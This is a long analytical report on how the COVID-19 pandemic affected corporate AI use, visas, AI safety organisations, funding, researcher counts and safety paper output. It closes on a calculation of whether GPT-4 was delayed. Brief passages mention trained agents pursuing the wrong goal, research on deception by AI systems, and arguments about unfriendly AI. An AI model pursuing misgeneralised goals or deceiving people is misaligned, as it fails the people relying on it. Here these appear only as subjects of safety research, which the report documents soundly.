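Surveys suggest that ordinary companies stopped expanding their use of AI in 2020. *Why corporate use of A.I. flatlined in 2020* (Vanian, 2021) describes a survey of 3,754 people by O'Reilly Media, a technology publisher. Of these, 26% said their organisations had AI products that earned revenue and 35% said theirs were evaluating or testing AI, nearly the same as a year earlier. Rachel Roumeliotis, a vice president at O'Reilly, thought this might be because the survey had three times as many respondents as the previous one. If most of the new respondents were beginners, they could have hidden progress among the others. But Roumeliotis also knew of companies that had delayed AI projects to save money. Video-conferencing software for staff at home was more urgent than a system that might not pay off for years.

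The consulting firm McKinsey found much the same. In its 2020 survey of 2,395 people, about 50% said their organisation used AI in at least one part of the business. The figure for 2019 was 58%, but McKinsey had asked the question differently. Use rose to 56% in 2021 and stayed between 50% and 60% in 2022. Stanford HAI claimed in a March 2021 article that adoption had increased in 2020, but its own report from the same month found no increase.

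McKinsey also asked how the pandemic had affected companies' investment in AI. Half of respondents said their company's investment had not changed, 27% said it had increased and fewer than a quarter said it had decreased. Health care and car companies were the most likely to report increases. AI use could have stayed flat even as some companies invested more, because a company can spend more on systems it already has, and new projects take time to come into service.

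A pause in corporate use of AI probably did little to slow research in the short run. Few of these companies trained large models, and the laboratories that did were not yet getting most of their income from corporate customers.

### Visas and foreign students

On 22 June 2020 President Trump suspended the entry of new workers on several types of visa until the end of the year, and he later extended the order to March 2021. It covered the H-1B visa, which American technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners, and visas for transfers within multinational companies and some exchange programmes. American AI research was heavily exposed to such limits. In 2019, international students made up 64.3% of new AI PhD graduates in North America, and 81.8% of them stayed in the United States.

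The order did not apply to people already in the country, so a foreign student finishing a doctorate at Stanford could still take a job at Google. It mainly blocked recruits from abroad. A large company could employ some of them remotely or in an office in London or Toronto, which would have moved their work elsewhere without stopping it. Start-ups and universities had fewer such options.

The number of new AI PhDs who left North America rose from 19 in 2019 to 32 in 2020, and the share taking jobs in industry fell from 65.7% to 60.2%. Stanford HAI suggests that the departures may have affected the industry share. But 13 more departures are too few to show that the visa order caused the increase, and some of these graduates may have accepted jobs abroad before the pandemic.

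The loss of new students was much larger. American consulates stopped routine visa interviews in March 2020, and new students could not enter the country for courses taught entirely online. In its annual census, the Institute of International Education found that the number of new international students across all subjects and levels fell by 46% in the 2020–21 academic year. A year later, the number had almost returned to its earlier level.

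The effect on AI research was probably much smaller. Suppose American AI departments admit 100 students a year to five-year doctorates, 64 of them from abroad, and half of the foreign students stay away for one year. The departments lose 32 students out of about 500 in training, or 6%. The loss is smaller if some of the 32 start a year late. If some study in another country instead, AI research as a whole loses less than American universities do.

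## What happened to AI safety research?

AI safety organisations mostly kept working through the pandemic, but they lost many of the workshops that brought new people into the field, and several spent less than they had planned. Several new organisations and training programmes began in 2021, with few known links to the pandemic. No count of people or papers is precise enough to show whether safety work as a whole slowed for a year or two.

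### A small field in a few cities

Very few people worked full-time on AI safety at the start of 2020. A Vox article that year put the number of technical researchers at about 50 worldwide, and a 2021 presentation put it below 100. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, later estimated that the number had grown from about 30 in 2017 to about 100 in 2022. These figures cover people trying to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI, so they exclude most researchers working on algorithmic bias or self-driving cars.

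Most AI safety researchers worked in about a dozen groups in a few places. Two were in Berkeley: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which did mathematical research on alignment, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a university group. OpenAI was across the bay in San Francisco. The Future of Humanity Institute was in Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, and DeepMind's safety team in London.

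Newcomers often entered the field by meeting people already in it. MIRI helped run four-day workshops for computer scientists at a house in Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco, and some participants later took jobs at MIRI and other safety organisations. The AI Safety Camp brought beginners together for ten days to work on a research project. Few universities taught the subject, so little could replace these events if they stopped.

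### MIRI's failed research programme

MIRI moved most of its operations to rural areas in March 2020 and relied more on remote work. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2020) said it was "largely happy with the results". It also reported limited progress on the research programme its leaders had been most excited about, which they had started in 2017. Nate Soares, the executive director, wrote that the programme had "largely failed".

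The update does not support blaming the pandemic for the programme's failure, despite the timing. MIRI had already said in December 2019, before the first lockdowns, that it was disappointed with the programme's concrete results. Soares was unsure why the programme had failed and named three possible reasons: mistakes in carrying it out, the difficulty of the subject, and flaws in the underlying theory. He also thought the work was moving too slowly given how soon highly capable AI might arrive.

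If anything, the pandemic may have helped MIRI abandon its 2017 programme sooner. Many of its researchers spent the year living and working together in quarantine groups, which they felt shortened their feedback cycles and led to more changes of direction. The biggest change was giving up the programme. This would count as a loss if progress were measured by research output, but ending a failing project early saves time.

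This account is limited as evidence because MIRI was judging its own productivity and kept most of its research private, so outsiders could not check. Its arrangements were also unusual. Colleagues who lived in the same house could still talk face to face, so they avoided the main disadvantage of video calls that Brucks and Levav found in their experiments. MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020 instead of the expected $6.8 million, mostly because of relocation and precautions against the virus.

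Some staff left because of the change of direction, including most of the engineers by the end of 2021. MIRI also considered leaving Berkeley for good, partly because so many of its people had already moved out, but it decided to stay in the area.

### Researchers who switched to COVID-19

Some safety organisations were especially likely to divert effort to the pandemic because they studied global catastrophes of all kinds. The Future of Humanity Institute reported in the spring of 2020 that its biosecurity team had helped set up a study of diagnostic testing in Oxford and that its staff had advised the British and Czech governments. Jan Kulveit, who had taken part in an AI safety research programme that quarter, launched an epidemic forecasting website with several colleagues.

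Groups that supported the field also turned to the pandemic. The team behind LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place, built a database of resources on the virus, according to MIRI's *March 2020 Newsletter* (2020). 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to pursue careers in AI safety, among other causes, published advice on fighting the pandemic. Nobody has counted the hours of safety research lost to this work. In a field of perhaps 100 people, five switching for six months would have reduced the year's work by 2.5%.

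The Future of Humanity Institute still took on new research scholars in early 2020 and opened applications for its first summer fellowship. It later declined because Oxford's philosophy faculty, after years of administrative friction, froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020. The institute closed in 2024. The freeze coincided with the pandemic, so its effect on staff numbers could be mistaken for the pandemic's.

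### Lost workshops at a growing organisation

The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020), a London group of about ten people that studies how AI could cause suffering on a vast scale, reported both losses and growth. It held none of its planned research workshops and decided against online versions, which it lacked the staff to run and expected to be less useful. It also missed a chance to speak at a San Francisco conference that the organisers cancelled.

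One of the centre's associates developed a paper from conversations at a workshop in 2019, according to a footnote in its report. No such conversations could take place at a workshop in 2020, and there is no record of the papers that might have come from them.

But the centre also hired six people for its research team in 2020. It ran its first summer fellowship, receiving 67 applications and making 11 offers. All 11 accepted, though two postponed until 2021. At least four of the centre's hires came directly from the fellowship.

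Some of these hires came from other safety organisations, so they did not increase the total number of researchers in the field. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six, left AI Impacts, which shrank to one or two people for most of 2021. Rohin Shah, who wrote a widely read newsletter on alignment, moved from CHAI to DeepMind.

### Spending below plan

Many safety organisations spent less than they planned in 2020. The table compares plans and spending at four of them, using figures they supplied for prospective donors. CSER's figures are for academic years, so only about half of the year listed as "2020" fell within the pandemic.

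| Organisation | Spent in 2019 | Planned for 2020 | Spent in 2020 | Planned for 2021 | Spent in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | $2.0 million | about $2.1 million | $1.65 million | $2.2 million | $1.25 million |
| CSER | £0.8 million | £1.1 million | £0.85 million | £1.2 million | £1.3 million |
| Ought | $1.2 million | $2.5 million | $1.2 million | $1.4 million | $1.4 million |
| MIRI | $6.1 million | $6.8 million | $7.5 million | $6.5 million | about $7.5 million |

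CHAI shows the largest effect. Its spending was about 20% below plan in 2020 and 43% below plan in 2021, and the pandemic was the stated reason both times. The second shortfall is surprising, because scientists in general had recovered most of their working hours by January 2021. Ought, a small San Francisco non-profit that studied how to break hard questions into easier ones, spent less than half of its 2020 budget. It attributed this to slow hiring and to ending its experiments with human participants, and the pandemic may have had little to do with either.

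Spending is a poor measure of research. A group that cancels flights and conferences saves money without necessarily doing less work, whereas an unfilled research post means lost work. The published totals do not separate these two kinds of saving. MIRI's extra spending in 2020 overstates any growth in its research, since much of the money went on relocation.

The shortfalls show that a lack of money did not hold these groups back. CHAI had about $3.9 million in cash and pledges at the end of 2020 and about $11 million a year later.

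### Workshops and research camps

Larger events moved online more easily. CHAI (2020) held its annual workshop by video in May 2020, with talks, discussions and one-to-one meetings. About 150 people attended, compared with 90 in 2019, 50 in 2018 and 30 in 2017. Attendance grew by about 67%, after growing by 67% in 2018 and 80% in 2019. CHAI chose participants mainly on the recommendation of previous ones, so casual viewers don't explain the rise. But attendance figures don't measure whether people formed as many collaborations as they would have in person.

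The *Predicted AI alignment event/meeting calendar*, which a volunteer kept until April 2020, shows that many of that spring's events had become virtual by then. The organisers of the AI Safety Camp in Toronto had cancelled their in-person retreat and were putting together an online camp. The camp's spending fell from about $23,000 in 2019 to $11,000 in 2020, but an online camp does not have to pay for beds and meals.

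The camp continued online in 2021, and one of its teams produced a paper that drew wide attention. The team trained AI agents in simple video games and then changed the surroundings. Some agents kept their skills but pursued the wrong goal, such as running to where a coin had always been during training instead of to the coin. The online format evidently did not stop beginners from doing useful research.

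MIRI put its workshops for computer scientists on hold because of COVID-19 and had none planned as of 2023, according to its *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* page. The pandemic probably doesn't explain why the workshops did not restart after travel resumed. By then MIRI had given up its main research programme and had less reason to recruit for it.

### New organisations

Three of the best-known new safety organisations date from 2021, and former OpenAI staff started two of them. Most of OpenAI's safety team left around December 2020. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and others founded Anthropic, while Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, which began with theoretical work on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. At first, these two organisations drew researchers from OpenAI more than they brought new ones into the field.

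In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, Anthropic's founders explain that they had worked together before and started the company to make a focused bet on building reliable AI systems that people can understand and steer. Frederick AI's *Founder Story* quotes one founder recalling backyard conversations during the pandemic, held six feet apart and in masks. The quotation is second-hand, and it presents the pandemic as an inconvenience rather than a reason for starting the company.

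The connection with GPT-3 is much closer. Dario Amodei had helped lead the team that built it, and several of his co-founders had worked on it or on the scaling laws behind it, which predict how models improve with more compute. Most of the work on GPT-3 came before the lockdowns, so the disagreements about what to do next would probably have arisen without a pandemic.

The third organisation, Redwood Research, set out to test safety ideas on working AI systems. Its first project was to stop a language model from adding violence to the stories it continued. One of its founders, Buck Shlegeris, was a researcher at MIRI in March 2020.

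Other groups grew out of older ones. The Centre for the Governance of AI left the Future of Humanity Institute in 2021 to become independent of the University of Oxford and to allow its head, Allan Dafoe, to join DeepMind. AI Safety Support, which coaches people early in their careers, grew out of the AI Safety Camp in 2020.

### New training programmes

Online courses began to partly replace the cancelled workshops. A student group in Cambridge developed a reading course, later called AI Safety Fundamentals, in which small groups discussed assigned texts by video each week. One cohort in 2021 had around 150 participants, which was more than the lower estimates of the number of full-time technical researchers in the field. Most participants did not become researchers, but the course could reach people who would never have flown to California for a workshop.

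The programme now called MATS matched aspiring researchers with established ones. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative ran its small first cohort in the winter of 2021–22. By the summer of 2022, the programme had about six mentors and 31 fellows.

| New in 2020–22 | Pandemic | GPT-3 | New money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Shaped how founders met | Founders had built it | $124 million in 2021, $580 million in 2022 |
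| Alignment Research Center | No stated link | Founder came from OpenAI | Did not need donations in 2021 |
| Redwood Research | No stated link | First project used a language model | Amply funded in 2021 |
| Online AI Safety Camp | Replaced a cancelled retreat | No stated link | Very small budget in 2020 |
| AI Safety Fundamentals | Online, but no stated link | No stated link | No stated link |
| MATS | No stated link | No stated link | No stated link |

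Only the online camp is documented as a result of the pandemic. The reading course may also have benefited, since by 2021 people were used to meeting strangers on video calls. But it might have started online anyway to serve a scattered audience.

### Does Anthropic count as safety work?

Anthropic works on both AI safety and capabilities. Its founders wanted to make advanced AI safe, and its first paper, from December 2021, used a language model to study alignment. But the company also trains some of the most capable models in the world, and the skills its founders gained working on GPT-3 are useful for both.

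Estimates of AI safety funding in these years depend on whether they include investment in Anthropic. This report counts the $580 million Anthropic raised in 2022 as investment in AI companies. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led that round, and he also funded efforts to reduce the dangers of AI. Fortune (2025) puts FTX's investment in Anthropic at $500 million. If that counts as safety funding, it was about seven times what Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the field, gave to AI work in 2021.

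The FTX money was also an investment rather than a gift. After FTX collapsed, its administrators sold the stake for $884 million and used the proceeds to repay customers.

### Donations during the pandemic

Charitable funding for safety work grew during the pandemic, although the largest grants distort the totals. Open Philanthropy gave roughly $19 million to AI work in 2020 and $68.5 million in 2021. But $47 million of the 2021 total went to CSET, the Georgetown centre that ran Foretell and worked mostly on security policy and nearer-term questions. Without that grant, the 2021 total would have been $21.5 million.

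Smaller funders grew faster. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports individuals and small projects, increased its grants from about $1.5 million to $5 million, about two-thirds of which went to AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, backed mainly by the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, distributed about $19 million in 2021, including nearly $14 million for AI.

Part of this money came from the rise in cryptocurrencies. Large cryptocurrency donations helped raise MIRI's reserves from about $13 million to $30 million in 2021. Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute at least $25 million. Bitcoin's price rose more than ninefold between January 2020 and November 2021. The pandemic's low interest rates probably contributed to that rise and so made some of these donors richer, though how much is unknown. The effect did not last, because their wealth fell sharply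 in 2022.

New funding takes time to produce research. At the end of 2021, MIRI had five years' worth of spending in reserve and was still looking for a new direction. A grant can fund a doctoral student immediately, but that student may need several years before they can supervise anyone else.

### How many people worked on safety?

The most detailed headcount, from 2022, put the field at about 300 technical and 100 non-technical researchers. It lists safety organisations and estimates the staff of each from team pages, publications and LinkedIn profiles, converting part-time work into full-time equivalents. It counts only people whose work is meant to reduce existential risk from advanced AI.

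These numbers are rough. Other estimates from the same year put the technical group at between 100 and 200 people. An early version of the non-technical list put the total at 93, but one reader argued that about 55 was more accurate because several of the policy centres on it mostly studied other things. 80,000 Hours estimated about 300 people in total, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,500. The sixfold increase implied by the figures of 50 for 2020 and 300 for 2022 therefore almost certainly did not happen.

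A 2025 version of the headcount found about 600 technical and 500 non-technical AI safety workers. In its estimates, which go back to 2010, the technical group grew by an average of 21% a year, slowly until about 2020 and much faster after that.

That chart could not have shown any harm from the pandemic, even though it appears to show there was none, because it uses each organisation's current number of staff for every year since its founding. Suppose a group started in 2015, had ten researchers in 2019, fell to six in 2020 and reached 20 in 2025. The chart would show 20 researchers for every year from 2015 to 2025, so the loss of four in 2020 would not appear.

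The same assumption exaggerates the growth around 2020. A group that started in 2021 with three people and has 40 today adds 40 to the total for 2021. When researchers leave one organisation to start another, as some at OpenAI did, the chart adds the new group's staff without subtracting those who left from the old one. The chart also includes few organisations that have closed, since 67 of the 70 on the technical list were still active in 2025.

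The method has produced at least one estimate that its author considers too high, about 50 technical researchers in 2015. A reader who knew the field at the time would have guessed 30 at most. The 2022 version assumed instead that each organisation had grown at a constant rate, in a straight line, since its founding. This is more realistic over a decade, but it cannot show a dip in 2020 either. The charts do show that people kept founding safety organisations during the pandemic, and that many of these survived.

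### Articles on alignment

For *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected articles from arXiv and the Alignment Forum, a curated website where researchers post ideas and results. The yearly total rose from fewer than 20 in 2017 to more than 400 by 2022. Some of that growth reflects a change in where people wrote, because the forum opened only in 2018. Many forum posts are also much shorter than a paper.

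In Kirchner and colleagues' data, the number of alignment papers on arXiv dropped sharply after 2019, while posts on the forum kept increasing. The drop may not be an effect of the pandemic, because they suspected that their collection was missing papers. They had started from a bibliography compiled in 2020 and added later papers by hand, so they were more likely to have missed recent ones.

To find the missing papers, they trained a classifier to tell the alignment papers they already had from other AI papers cited in them. They then ran it on the artificial intelligence section of arXiv and kept every paper that scored above 75%. With these additions, the drop disappeared and the arXiv count rose about as fast as the forum count.

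The correction removes the evidence for a collapse, but it is weak evidence of growth. In tests, the classifier scored a randomly chosen alignment paper above a randomly chosen other paper only about 75% of the time. It added 4,621 papers to the 707 collected by hand, far more than one would expect from a field of a few hundred people, so many of them were probably ordinary AI papers. The number of AI papers was growing, so a classifier that wrongly accepted a fixed share of them would have shown rising output even if alignment research had not grown.

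The forum posts are better evidence on timing because researchers can publish them within days of having an idea. A severe disruption in the spring of 2020 should therefore have shown up in that year's posts. A fall in slower work, such as large experiments or training new researchers, could still have gone unnoticed. A few prolific authors also have a large influence on the total, since most people in the data wrote fewer than five articles while some wrote more than 60.

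## Did safety research gain or lose ground on capabilities research?

Safety research probably did not lose much ground to capabilities research during the pandemic. At the main machine-learning conferences, its share of papers was about the same in 2021 as in 2020 and higher in 2022. But only 31 papers in 2021 counted as safety work, too few to rule out a fall of a quarter or more in that share. Writers on AI risk had disagreed since 2013 about whether a slowdown would favour safety or capabilities work, and the pandemic provides better evidence about their premises than about their conclusions.

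### The case that slower growth helps safety

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, argued that a slower economy would improve the odds of a good outcome from advanced AI. "FAI" stands for friendly AI, meaning highly capable AI whose goals are good for humanity. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, expected most ordinary AI research to lead to unfriendly AI instead. The argument has four steps:

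1. The long-term outcome depends mainly on whether somebody works out how to build friendly AI before somebody else builds the unfriendly kind.
2. Friendly AI requires mathematical insights that build on one another, so extra researchers can't shorten the work by much.
3. Developers can put unfriendly AI together from many pieces, which large numbers of people can work on at the same time. Raw computing power also helps them more.
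4. Economic growth supplies people, money and computers, so it speeds up unfriendly AI more than friendly AI.

Slower growth would therefore give safety researchers more time. Yudkowsky preferred a world where unfriendly AI was due in 2055 to one where it was due in 2035, but he did not think trying to slow the economy would be a good use of anyone's effort.

A later example from the same side of the debate illustrates the second step with numbers. Suppose that aligning an advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can do 900 of these in parallel, in blocks of five years. The other 100 belong to four problems that each take 25 consecutive years. There is just enough time if advanced AI is 26 years away, but if it arrives in 24, no number of extra researchers can finish the work in time.

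The same example shows that a crisis helps safety only if it delays advanced AI more than it delays work on those four problems. If lockdowns set both back by a year, safety research gains no ground.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who commented on the post, gave a different illustration. Suppose that unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and friendly AI takes 2,000, and that each year people do ten units of work on unfriendly AI and one on friendly AI. Without growth, unfriendly AI arrives in 100 years. If both kinds of work grow by 5% a year, it arrives in about 35. Either way, researchers have done only 100 units of safety work by then, a twentieth of what they need. When growth speeds up both kinds of work equally, slower growth adds no safety work before unfriendly AI arrives. It only allows more time for something else to change, such as how many people take the problem seriously.

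### Objections to the argument

Christiano (2014) argued in *On progress and prosperity* that the overall speed of progress has little effect on the very long run. People create most of the dangers that could permanently damage civilisation, so faster progress brings those dangers closer almost as quickly as it brings the means of coping with them. Replacing the world of 1800 with that of 1900 would have made the next century much more pleasant, but the same events would have followed 100 years sooner. Christiano thought *differential progress* matters more, meaning how fast people solve problems compared with how fast they create them.

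Christiano later applied this reasoning to AI in an interview with 80,000 Hours, quoted in *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research*. He thought that if safety and capabilities work both went 20% faster, it would matter little for alignment. According to notes published by Open Philanthropy (2015), he was highly uncertain how speeding up AI alone would affect existential risk. Society might be less prepared, but AI could help with other dangers. GiveWell (2015) also found the effect very unclear, using a simple model based on a survey of participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks.

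In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Christiano objected that the argument depends on too many claims being true at once. He listed five, including that sequential depth is the main difficulty of safety work and that a 1% boost to the economy noticeably changes how AI researchers divide their work. He gave none of them more than a 50% chance and all five together less than 1%. Yudkowsky replied that almost any event looks improbable if someone splits one path to it into enough steps, and put the odds that friendly AI contains such sequential problems between 2:1 and 4:1.

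In *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, Katja Grace accepted the other assumptions but thought growth would have the opposite effect. She pointed out that a more productive economy lets each person do more in a lifetime. A researcher who spends less time on driving and chores has more time to think. One person can then do in sequence the work that several people would have shared, and safety research supposedly needs this kind of sequential work.

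Another objection is that safety researchers need advanced models to study. They can learn little about deception, for example, from a language model too weak to deceive anyone. One version of this argument is based on the assumption that making AI look a year more advanced today brings the most dangerous systems forward by only half a year, because building hardware and training researchers take time regardless. A crisis that delayed visible progress by a year would then give safety researchers a year more with weak models and half a year less with strong ones. If time with strong models is twice as useful, the two effects cancel out.

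### What each view predicts for 2020 to 2022

Yudkowsky was comparing long-run economic growth rates of 1% and 4%, so a single recession is a weak test of his argument. Still, each view suggests how a slowdown should affect safety's share of AI research.

| View | Expected effect of a slowdown |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Safety's share rises, because capabilities work depends more on money and numbers |
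| Christiano | Little change, because both kinds of work slow down |
| Grace | Safety's share falls, because each researcher gets less done |
| Safety needs advanced models | Safety work stalls if better models come late, and picks up when they arrive |

These predictions apply only if the pandemic slowed capabilities work, and there is little sign that it slowed that work much. A steady share would therefore be compatible with all four views, while a large rise or fall would be more informative.

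### Safety papers at three conferences

The most useful evidence is a 2026 study of all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019. The study used a language model to classify each paper by its title and abstract, separating AI safety from general capabilities, from ethics and fairness, and from research on truthfulness, reliability and explaining what models do.

| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Safety share | 95% range for the share |
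|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.33% | 0.15–0.63% |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.71% | 0.46–1.04% |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.66% | 0.45–0.94% |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 0.96% | 0.71–1.27% |

The ranges account only for chance variation. A field that averages 31 such papers a year could easily produce 25 or 37 in a given year.

Because of publication lag, 2021 is the first year that mostly reflects research done during the pandemic. The study found 31 safety papers that year, very close to the 33 or so expected if safety had kept its 2020 share. But these counts are too small to detect a modest change, since a real fall of 10% would have removed only about three papers. Allowing for chance in both years, the share could have fallen by as much as 44% or risen by as much as 58%.

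Errors by the language model add to the uncertainty. If it wrongly labelled one in every thousand non-safety papers as safety work, about five of the 31 safety papers counted in 2021 would be errors.

An unchanged share may also be the wrong baseline, since interest in safety was growing. The share reached 1.5% in 2023. If it had grown at a constant rate from 2019 to that level, there would have been about 33 safety papers in 2021 and 52 in 2022, close to the 31 and 48 found. But this comparison can't reveal a slowdown that affected the whole period, because such a slowdown would have lowered the trend too.

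The share more than doubled between 2019 and 2020, but that trend starts from only nine safety papers, and a few more or fewer in 2019 would change it greatly. Another such increase would have meant about 70 safety papers in 2021. Judged against that projection, the actual 31 would look like a sharp fall from the trend, which is a very different conclusion.

### Broader and narrower definitions

*The state of global AI safety research*, from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), used a much broader definition and counted about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, or about 2% of all AI research. The annual number of safety articles grew by 315% over the period, while AI research as a whole grew by 121%.

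| Count | Period | Growth in safety papers | Growth in all AI papers | Change in safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | 2017–2022 | 315% | 121% | +88% |
| Three conferences | 2019–2022 | 433% | 85% | +188% |
| Three conferences | 2020–2022 | 85% | 36% | +36% |

All three rows show safety research gaining ground, but by very different amounts. In the conference comparison, safety papers grew by 433% when measured from 2019, but by 85% when measured from 2020. ETO's figure is based on far more articles and works out to annual growth of about 33% for safety and 17% for AI as a whole.

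Most of the articles ETO counted are not about preventing catastrophes, though. ETO's *How we define AI safety* defines the field as research on making AI systems work as intended in real-world conditions, with few harmful side effects. That includes algorithmic fairness, gender bias and explainable machine learning, which the conference study put in other categories. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* calls the definition "very broad" and says the model used to find the articles sometimes includes ones that don't fit it.

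The 315% growth figure also compares only the first and last years, so it could hide a pause in 2020. If output starts at 100 in 2017 and grows by 33% a year, it reaches about 415 in 2022. It also reaches about 415 if it stops growing in 2020 and then grows by 53% in each of the next two years, and the total number of articles over the six years is only about 7% lower. The only departure from trend that ETO noted was an especially big jump in 2023.

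Country figures do not isolate the pandemic years either. *AI safety*, a page in ETO's research almanac, shows that the number of safety articles by American authors grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, and the number by Chinese authors by 365%. The worldwide total is therefore a poor guide to the small groups in California and England that worked on risks from advanced AI.

A much narrower count suggests that safety research lost ground. Riedel and Deibel built a database of research motivated by the safety of transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change society profoundly). They found that technical papers from safety organisations fell by 32%, from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020. The largest contributors, including CHAI, DeepMind and OpenAI, all published fewer. With papers from other organisations included, the total fell by 11%, from 92 to 82. Over the same year, the number of papers accepted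 at the three conferences rose by 36%.

Riedel and Deibel probably missed many papers from 2020, because organisations had not yet recorded their newest work and earlier reviews could not include it. If their numbers were complete, safety would have lost a lot of ground that year. They named the pandemic as a possible cause of the drop but did not find any explanation convincing. A similar drop in Kirchner and colleagues' data disappeared after a wider search.

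Papers on governance and forecasting in the database did not decline, though either a pandemic or an incomplete search should have affected them too. Technical work rose instead of falling if blog and forum posts are included, so some researchers may have published in a different form. Most of the fall in technical papers was in conference papers, but the 2026 study found almost three times as many safety papers at the main conferences in 2020 as in 2019. The two counts differ partly because the largest safety topic at the conferences in those years was adversarial robustness, which concerns inputs designed to make a model fail. Riedel and Deibel excluded papers on this topic if researchers would probably have written them without any concern about transformative AI.

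### Papers and useful progress

Safety research can gain a larger share of papers without gaining a larger share of useful progress. A newcomer to the field collected nearly 4,000 safety papers for *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* and thought that most were not substantive and that academics wrote many of them mainly to advance their careers. Capabilities papers surely include weak work too, so safety's share of useful research could be higher or lower than its share of papers.

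ETO found that safety articles averaged 33 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. Counting citations instead of articles would therefore roughly double safety's share, from 2% to 4%. But a frequently cited paper on explaining medical predictions may do nothing to make advanced AI safer.

Some work also moves from one category to the other. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, a proxy count of RLHF papers on arXiv rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, as the method went from a safety topic to standard practice. RLHF made models more useful and better behaved, so a 2021 paper on it could have advanced both capabilities and safety research.

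Even a perfect measure of each side's share would not show whether safety research will be finished in time. In Dai's example, doubling the safety work done each year would raise its share from about 9% to nearly 17%, but researchers would still have done only a tenth of the safety work needed by the time unfriendly AI arrived.

### How the premises held up

The pandemic is evidence against the premise that a weaker economy means less capabilities work. World output fell in 2020, but private investment in AI grew and Nvidia sold far more data-centre chips. In the 2013 discussion, Yudkowsky agreed with a commenter that research is such a small part of the economy that almost any other effect can dominate it. During the pandemic, cheap borrowing and demand for online services did.

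Capabilities work proved easy to continue because a few engineers could run thousands of chips from home. It is less clear that more money sped it up. Private investment in AI doubled in 2021, but the compute used in the largest training runs did not accelerate to match. This is only weak evidence that money made little difference, since start-ups spend investors' money on much besides training. There is also a general reason to expect limited gains from hiring more researchers. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that two teams making the same discovery achieve little more than one. Extra researchers help only if they can divide a problem into different tasks and combine the results.

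If safety work depends on long sequences of insights, the pandemic may not have helped it. In Gao and colleagues' survey, scientists' new projects fell much more than their publications in 2020, so new ideas seem to have suffered more than the completion of existing work. If safety research relies more on new ideas than capabilities research does, a pandemic should hurt it more, even though an ordinary recession might not.

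MIRI came closest to the kind of research Yudkowsky had in mind. Its main programme failed even though it had enough money and many of its researchers could keep working together in 2020. More time does not help a programme that takes the wrong approach. Safety research has also changed since 2013. In the list of notable events in *A genealogy of AI safety*, theoretical foundations and strategy made up 67% of events in 2005–2013 but 6% in 2024–2026.

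The evidence best fits the idea that safety research needs advanced models. Redwood Research's first project and Anthropic's first paper both came after GPT-3 and used language models. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, safety's share of papers at the three conferences rose from 1.0% that year to 1.5% in 2023 and 4.2% in 2024. Before ChatGPT, the conferences had almost no papers on topics such as deception by AI systems and tests for dangerous capabilities.

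ChatGPT brought public attention and money as well as better models. *A genealogy of AI safety* estimates that funding for AI governance work rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. Growth in safety work followed an advance in capabilities, whether researchers needed the models themselves or the interest they created. If the pandemic had delayed ChatGPT by a year, much of that growth would probably have come a year later too.

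## How large a slowdown could the records hide?

The records could easily hide a delay of about six months in AI progress, but probably not one of more than a year. Any estimate depends mainly on how fast we assume the field would have grown without the pandemic. GPT-4 came out seven months late under one assumption and ten months early under another.

### Why growth does not rule out a slowdown

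A fast-growing field can lose months of progress and still show rapid growth. If the compute used in the largest training runs would have grown 4.2-fold in a year, but a crisis sets developers back three months, compute still grows 2.9-fold that year.

Researchers usually separate a cause from a coincidence by comparing many cases, or by comparing people the cause affected with people it didn't. Neither is possible here, because only one pandemic on this scale has occurred in the era of modern AI, and it affected researchers in every country. Even those in places with few restrictions faced the same chip shortage and read the same preprints as everyone else.

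Two other developments in 2020 could have hidden a slowdown, because they gave companies a reason to spend more on training with or without a pandemic. In January, OpenAI researchers published their scaling laws for language models, and in May, GPT-3 showed what a larger model could do.

Trade limits, by contrast, could make the pandemic look more harmful than it was, because any damage they did to Chinese AI research could be mistaken for a delayed effect of the pandemic. The United States cut the Chinese company Huawei off from chips made with American technology in 2020, and in October 2022 it restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China.

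The technology boom is harder to classify. Lockdowns and cheap borrowing caused part of it, and that part belongs in the pandemic's net effect. But cloud computing was already growing, and nobody knows how much of the boom would have happened without the pandemic.

### Was GPT-4 late?

A shortfall in compute can be converted into a delay:

delay in years = ln(predicted compute / actual compute) / ln(yearly growth factor)

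If compute normally grows fourfold each year, a model with a quarter of the predicted compute is one year late. A negative delay means the model came early.

Projecting from GPT-3 (3 × 10²³ FLOP, May 2020) at 6.9x a year, Epoch AI's growth rate for frontier models before June 2020, gives about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023. GPT-4, which came out that month, used an estimated 2 × 10²⁵:

ln(6.6 × 10²⁵ / 2 × 10²⁵) / ln(6.9) ≈ 0.62 years

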